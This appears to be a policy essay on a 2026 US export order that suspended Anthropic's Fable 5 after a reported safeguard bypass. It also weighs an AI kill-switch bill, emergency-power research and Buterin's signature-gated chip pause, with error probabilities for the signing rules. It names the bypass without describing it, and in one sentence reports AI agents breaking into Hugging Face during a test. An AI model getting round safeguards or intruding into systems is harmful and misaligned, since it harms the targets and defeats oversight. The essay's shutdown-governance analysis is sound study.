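In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these models and future ones, according to a letter from Lutnick quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming work. The Commerce Department kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

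### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The letters take effect immediately and need no public consultation.

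He cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the government require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies problems with both. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the model's weights never leave the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked the power to regulate it. The other rule concerns military intelligence in a few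 countries, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off programmers in countries such as Canada.

The government's best reply may be that access gives away some of the technology itself, because someone can send a model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reverse-engineering compiled software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as an export under the export rules, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct some of the source code from it.

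Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He found the legal framework at least plausible because export rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include such information. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models and said nothing about particular answers.

No court decided the question. Legion, a legal software company that employs Canadian developers, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

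### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence as the risk and didn't mention the safeguard bypass. Elsewhere, officials said the bypass was the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had demonstrated it, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He described the result as making a cyber weapon usable. According to The Executive Brief's second-hand summary, *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a senior White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at the finding. In that account, Amodei asked for more time and information and did not promise to withdraw the model.

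Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It also said the technique had exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find too. After working with the government and Amazon for two weeks, it reported that every model it tested could reproduce the most serious result, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But it named the models, and the government hasn't published any evidence that contradicts the result. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong before and after the fix. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was. It doesn't show that officials acted in bad faith on 12 June, when they had an alarming report and had not yet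 seen these tests.

Some people suspected retaliation. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. But *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the government did ask OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, which suggests a more general worry about hacking. OpenAI complied, but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

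### Notice, evidence, scope, review and expiry

Even if the danger had been as bad as Sacks said, the process had serious faults. Very short notice makes sense when a warning would give attackers time to use a flaw before it closes. But here, Anthropic knew of no case in which the bypass had led to harm, and its customers got no notice. Legion said it had instantly lost its developers' main tool. A day's warning would have let such companies move their work to another model.

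The government also gave Anthropic too little evidence to respond to. Engineers who don't know what went wrong can only turn the whole model off. Officials may need to keep some intelligence secret, but they could have given the Amazon report to a few Anthropic engineers that evening.

The order was too wide in some respects and too narrow in others. It cut off users in allied countries and, in practice, Americans whom it didn't cover. It took Mythos 5 from people defending critical software, though the reported problem was in Fable 5's safeguards. As Rozenshtein noted, a ban on foreign employees could also exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the fault. Yet if Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could get the same help from several other models. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to send every hacking-related request to an older model until it had a fix, as Fable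 5 already did with requests that its classifiers blocked.

Anthropic could have sought review by suing or applying for a licence, but it chose to negotiate. Even after Legion went to court, Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quoted Anthropic as grateful to the administration for working quickly. A company that needs its main product back has good reason to avoid antagonizing the government. If it negotiates instead of suing, the public loses the chance of a ruling, and the government can make the same disputed claim next time.

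The order also applied "until further notice", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, so it ended when Lutnick was satisfied. This gave him a strong bargaining position. Anthropic's promises about future models may be sensible, and it had already supported testing before release. But when a company makes promises while its product is offline, the executive gains influence over later releases without a vote in Congress.

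The case still shows why governments might want this kind of power. A company can withdraw a closed model within hours. Amodei himself had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block models that an outside assessment found too risky. He limited this to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, and he wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order had none of these protections. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that it arguably met part of his test, since it concerned hacking and began with a warning from another company.

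### The shutdown power before Congress

Congress has begun to consider a power designed for such emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in response to certain incidents, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

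The bill has some odd gaps. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exclude any model in its first months, including Fable 5, which was three days old when Lutnick acted. The bill also leaves out incidents that happen during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but that attack began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

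A duty to consult other officials limits power much less than a duty to get their consent, and the officials all answer to the same president.

The bill was still in committee in late November, and the Senate had blocked an attempt to rush through a separate emergency bill in September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

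### What emergency powers have done elsewhere

AI shutdown orders are too new for anyone to have studied their effects, but political scientists have studied emergency powers in general. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. For example, if 4 in every 100 democracies declined in an ordinary year, about 7 in 100 would decline under a state of emergency.

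Emergency powers may not have caused the whole difference. An insurgency or an attempted coup can lead to a state of emergency and also damage democracy directly. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to help him do it. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as income or past conflict, but they can't easily measure what a leader intends.

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022) partly avoided this problem in *Emergencies* by starting with the text of constitutions. About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions, and most of these provisions were written before the crisis in which a government uses them. They scored how much the provisions favour the executive, then compared the scores with deaths in natural disasters, allowing for how severe each disaster was. More people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive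 more advantages, although one would expect stronger powers to save lives. Basic rights also suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily.

They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Another possibility is that countries with weak institutions both write generous emergency clauses and build unsafe houses. A comparison between countries can't fully separate these explanations.

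An order against one AI model is also far narrower than a state of emergency, which may let a government ban meetings or censor newspapers, so the 75% figure is a poor forecast of what a shutdown law would do. But the studies do undermine the assumption that an executive with more freedom will handle a crisis better, and supporters of a broad shutdown power should have to show why AI is different.

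### Making each renewal harder

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to let governments act quickly without letting emergencies become permanent. The executive could act alone only for a very short time, such as a week or two. The legislature could then approve the emergency by a simple majority for about two months. A two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, a second one 70%, and any further extension 80%.

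Because the threshold rises, a government soon needs its opponents' votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the incoming House after the November 2026 elections. With 259 seats, they could approve an emergency alone, since a simple majority is 218. The first renewal would take 261 votes, so they would need two from outside the party. At 80%, renewal would take 348 votes, and they would need 89 from outside. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committee that oversees the emergency, so that they have the information to decide how to vote.

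Current American law on national emergencies is almost the opposite of Ackerman's idea. A declaration lapses after a year, but the president can renew it alone, and if he opposes ending it, Congress needs enough votes to override his veto. Presidents have kept one emergency, over Iran, in force since 1979. South Africa's constitution is closer to Ackerman's idea, because every extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the National Assembly.

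Some emergencies last, and just over a fifth of the legislature could end a power that the country still needed, perhaps to embarrass the government. Ackerman would accept that risk and expect the legislature to handle a lasting problem with an ordinary law. His approach seems reasonable for faults in a closed model, which a developer can often repair in weeks. It would work less well for a model that nobody knew how to make safe, although the legislature could pass a permanent ban on that model during the months the emergency power lasted.

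Congress would be slow and rather political in judging one company's safeguards. It could use Ackerman's rising vote thresholds to renew the shutdown power itself, and leave individual orders to a panel of nine judges or experts. An order could require five votes to stay in force for the first two weeks, then six, seven and eight votes for successive extensions.

### Pausing the chips

A shutdown order works only if the developer obeys it. It can't recall a model whose weights are already public, and it doesn't bind a developer in another country. The alternative is to act on the hardware, because the largest models, wherever they come from, need many specialised chips.

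The first step would be to know where the chips are. Interest in location checks grew in late 2026 amid allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had helped get restricted Nvidia chips to China. These checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within about 300 kilometres. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the signal to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer.

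The check fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in a different device. It also gives whoever runs the servers a map of the world's computing power, which they could use to choose whose chips to switch off.

Buterin proposes a hardware pause as a fallback if liability proves too weak. Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that lets it run only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. If any of them refused to sign, all the chips would stop. His goal is to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, so that people could prepare for a dangerous new level of AI.

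Because the same signatures would work for every chip, the three bodies couldn't keep one company running while stopping its rival, or exempt an army, as governments can when they order a shutdown by law. The scheme would exclude consumer devices, and Buterin thinks the nuisance of getting a signature every week would discourage anyone from extending it to laptops. He calls the scheme a stopgap because he expects laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years.

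The proposal has the great merit of treating everyone alike, but that makes it a very blunt response to misuse. To stop one gang from using one model, the signatories would have to stop hospitals and banks too. The proposal suits a danger that has spread across many data centres, such as a published model too large for ordinary computers. It would not stop a small model running on a gaming PC, or models running on older chips that lack the component.

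Requiring signatures from all three bodies also creates a new target. An attacker who took one body offline for more than a week could halt industrial AI everywhere, and a government that controlled one could threaten to do the same. Signatures that lasted a month would make this harder but would slow a real pause. Any one body could also keep the chips stopped by continuing to withhold its signature. Ackerman's principle suggests relaxing the rule during a pause, so that chips need three signatures at first, two after a month and only one after six months. One body could still start a pause, but continuing it beyond a month would require more of them to agree.

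### How many bodies should have to agree

Choosing between these rules means weighing the risk of stopping the chips when there is no emergency against the risk of letting them run when there is one. Suppose three independent bodies each decide whether to sign off on letting the chips run. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly withholding its signature when there is no emergency and a 30% chance of wrongly signing when there is one.

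Suppose a system can keep running only if enough of three signatories approve. Each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing when the system is safe and a 30% chance of wrongly signing in a real emergency. If all three must sign, one wrongful refusal is enough to halt a safe system, and the probability of this is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If two signatures suffice, a wrongful halt takes at least two wrongful refusals, with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. In a real emergency, the three-signature rule fails to stop the system only if all three wrongly sign (0.3³, or 2.7%). The two-signature rule fails if at least two do (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%).

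| Rule for letting the chips run | Wrongful halt | Failure to halt in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 5% | 30% |
| All three must sign | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| Two signatures suffice | 0.7% | 21.6% |
| One of three signatures suffices | 0.01% | 65.7% |

With these numbers, requiring two signatures out of three leads to fewer missed emergencies and fewer wrongful halts than letting one body decide alone. That is a good argument against leaving the decision to a single official, as the June order did. Whether to require two signatures or three depends on how bad each error is. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, requiring three is better only when missing a real emergency is more than about 71 times as bad as a wrongful halt. A possible pandemic might well meet that threshold, but a flaw that helps people deface websites would not.

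Weekly signatures make wrongful halts a much bigger problem. If each body wrongly withheld its signature in 5% of weeks, the three-signature rule would produce more than seven wrongful halts a year. To keep the chance of a wrongful halt below 1% a year, each body could make that mistake only about once in 15,500 weeks. Under the two-signature rule, about once in 125 weeks would be good enough. Nobody should rely on an international body to err only once in 15,500 weeks, so routine signing probably needs the two-signature rule, with the stricter one reserved for a declared alarm.

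As with any set of vetoes, these results depend on the bodies judging independently. If they always agreed, perhaps because they relied on the same misleading test, the probabilities would go back to 5% and 30% under every rule.

### A checklist for an emergency power

A legislature that wants a power to stop dangerous AI systems could check its draft against these points:

1. The law lists the dangers that justify a stop. It also requires evidence that the model adds something attackers can't already get elsewhere. On Anthropic's evidence, the June finding would have failed this test.
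2. One official can act alone for a few days at most. A longer stop needs the consent of two out of three independent bodies, at least one of them outside the executive.
3. The developer gets the reasons and the technical evidence with the order. If some of the evidence is secret, a few cleared engineers and a judge can see it.
4. Officials use the narrowest stop that works. They might block one kind of request, slow the system down or make users return to an older version before they withdraw a model completely. People who are repairing the fault keep their access.
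5. The same rule applies to every model with the same ability, including copies that government agencies use. Otherwise, a stop could leave the government as the only user.
6. Each order ends after a fixed period, such as 14 days, and every renewal needs more votes than the last.
7. Customers can challenge an order as well as the developer, and a court can rule on it even after it has ended.
8. The government publishes its reasons within a set time, along with any promises the developer made to get the order lifted.
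9. Organisations that provide essential services have a backup they have tested. Greenberg Traurig advised companies after the June order to find every tool that could call the suspended models, including tools from outside suppliers, and to check a substitute before switching to it. A hospital should do this before an emergency, and should be able to work for a while without any AI model. If it can't, officials may hesitate to stop a dangerous system because the shutdown itself could kill patients.
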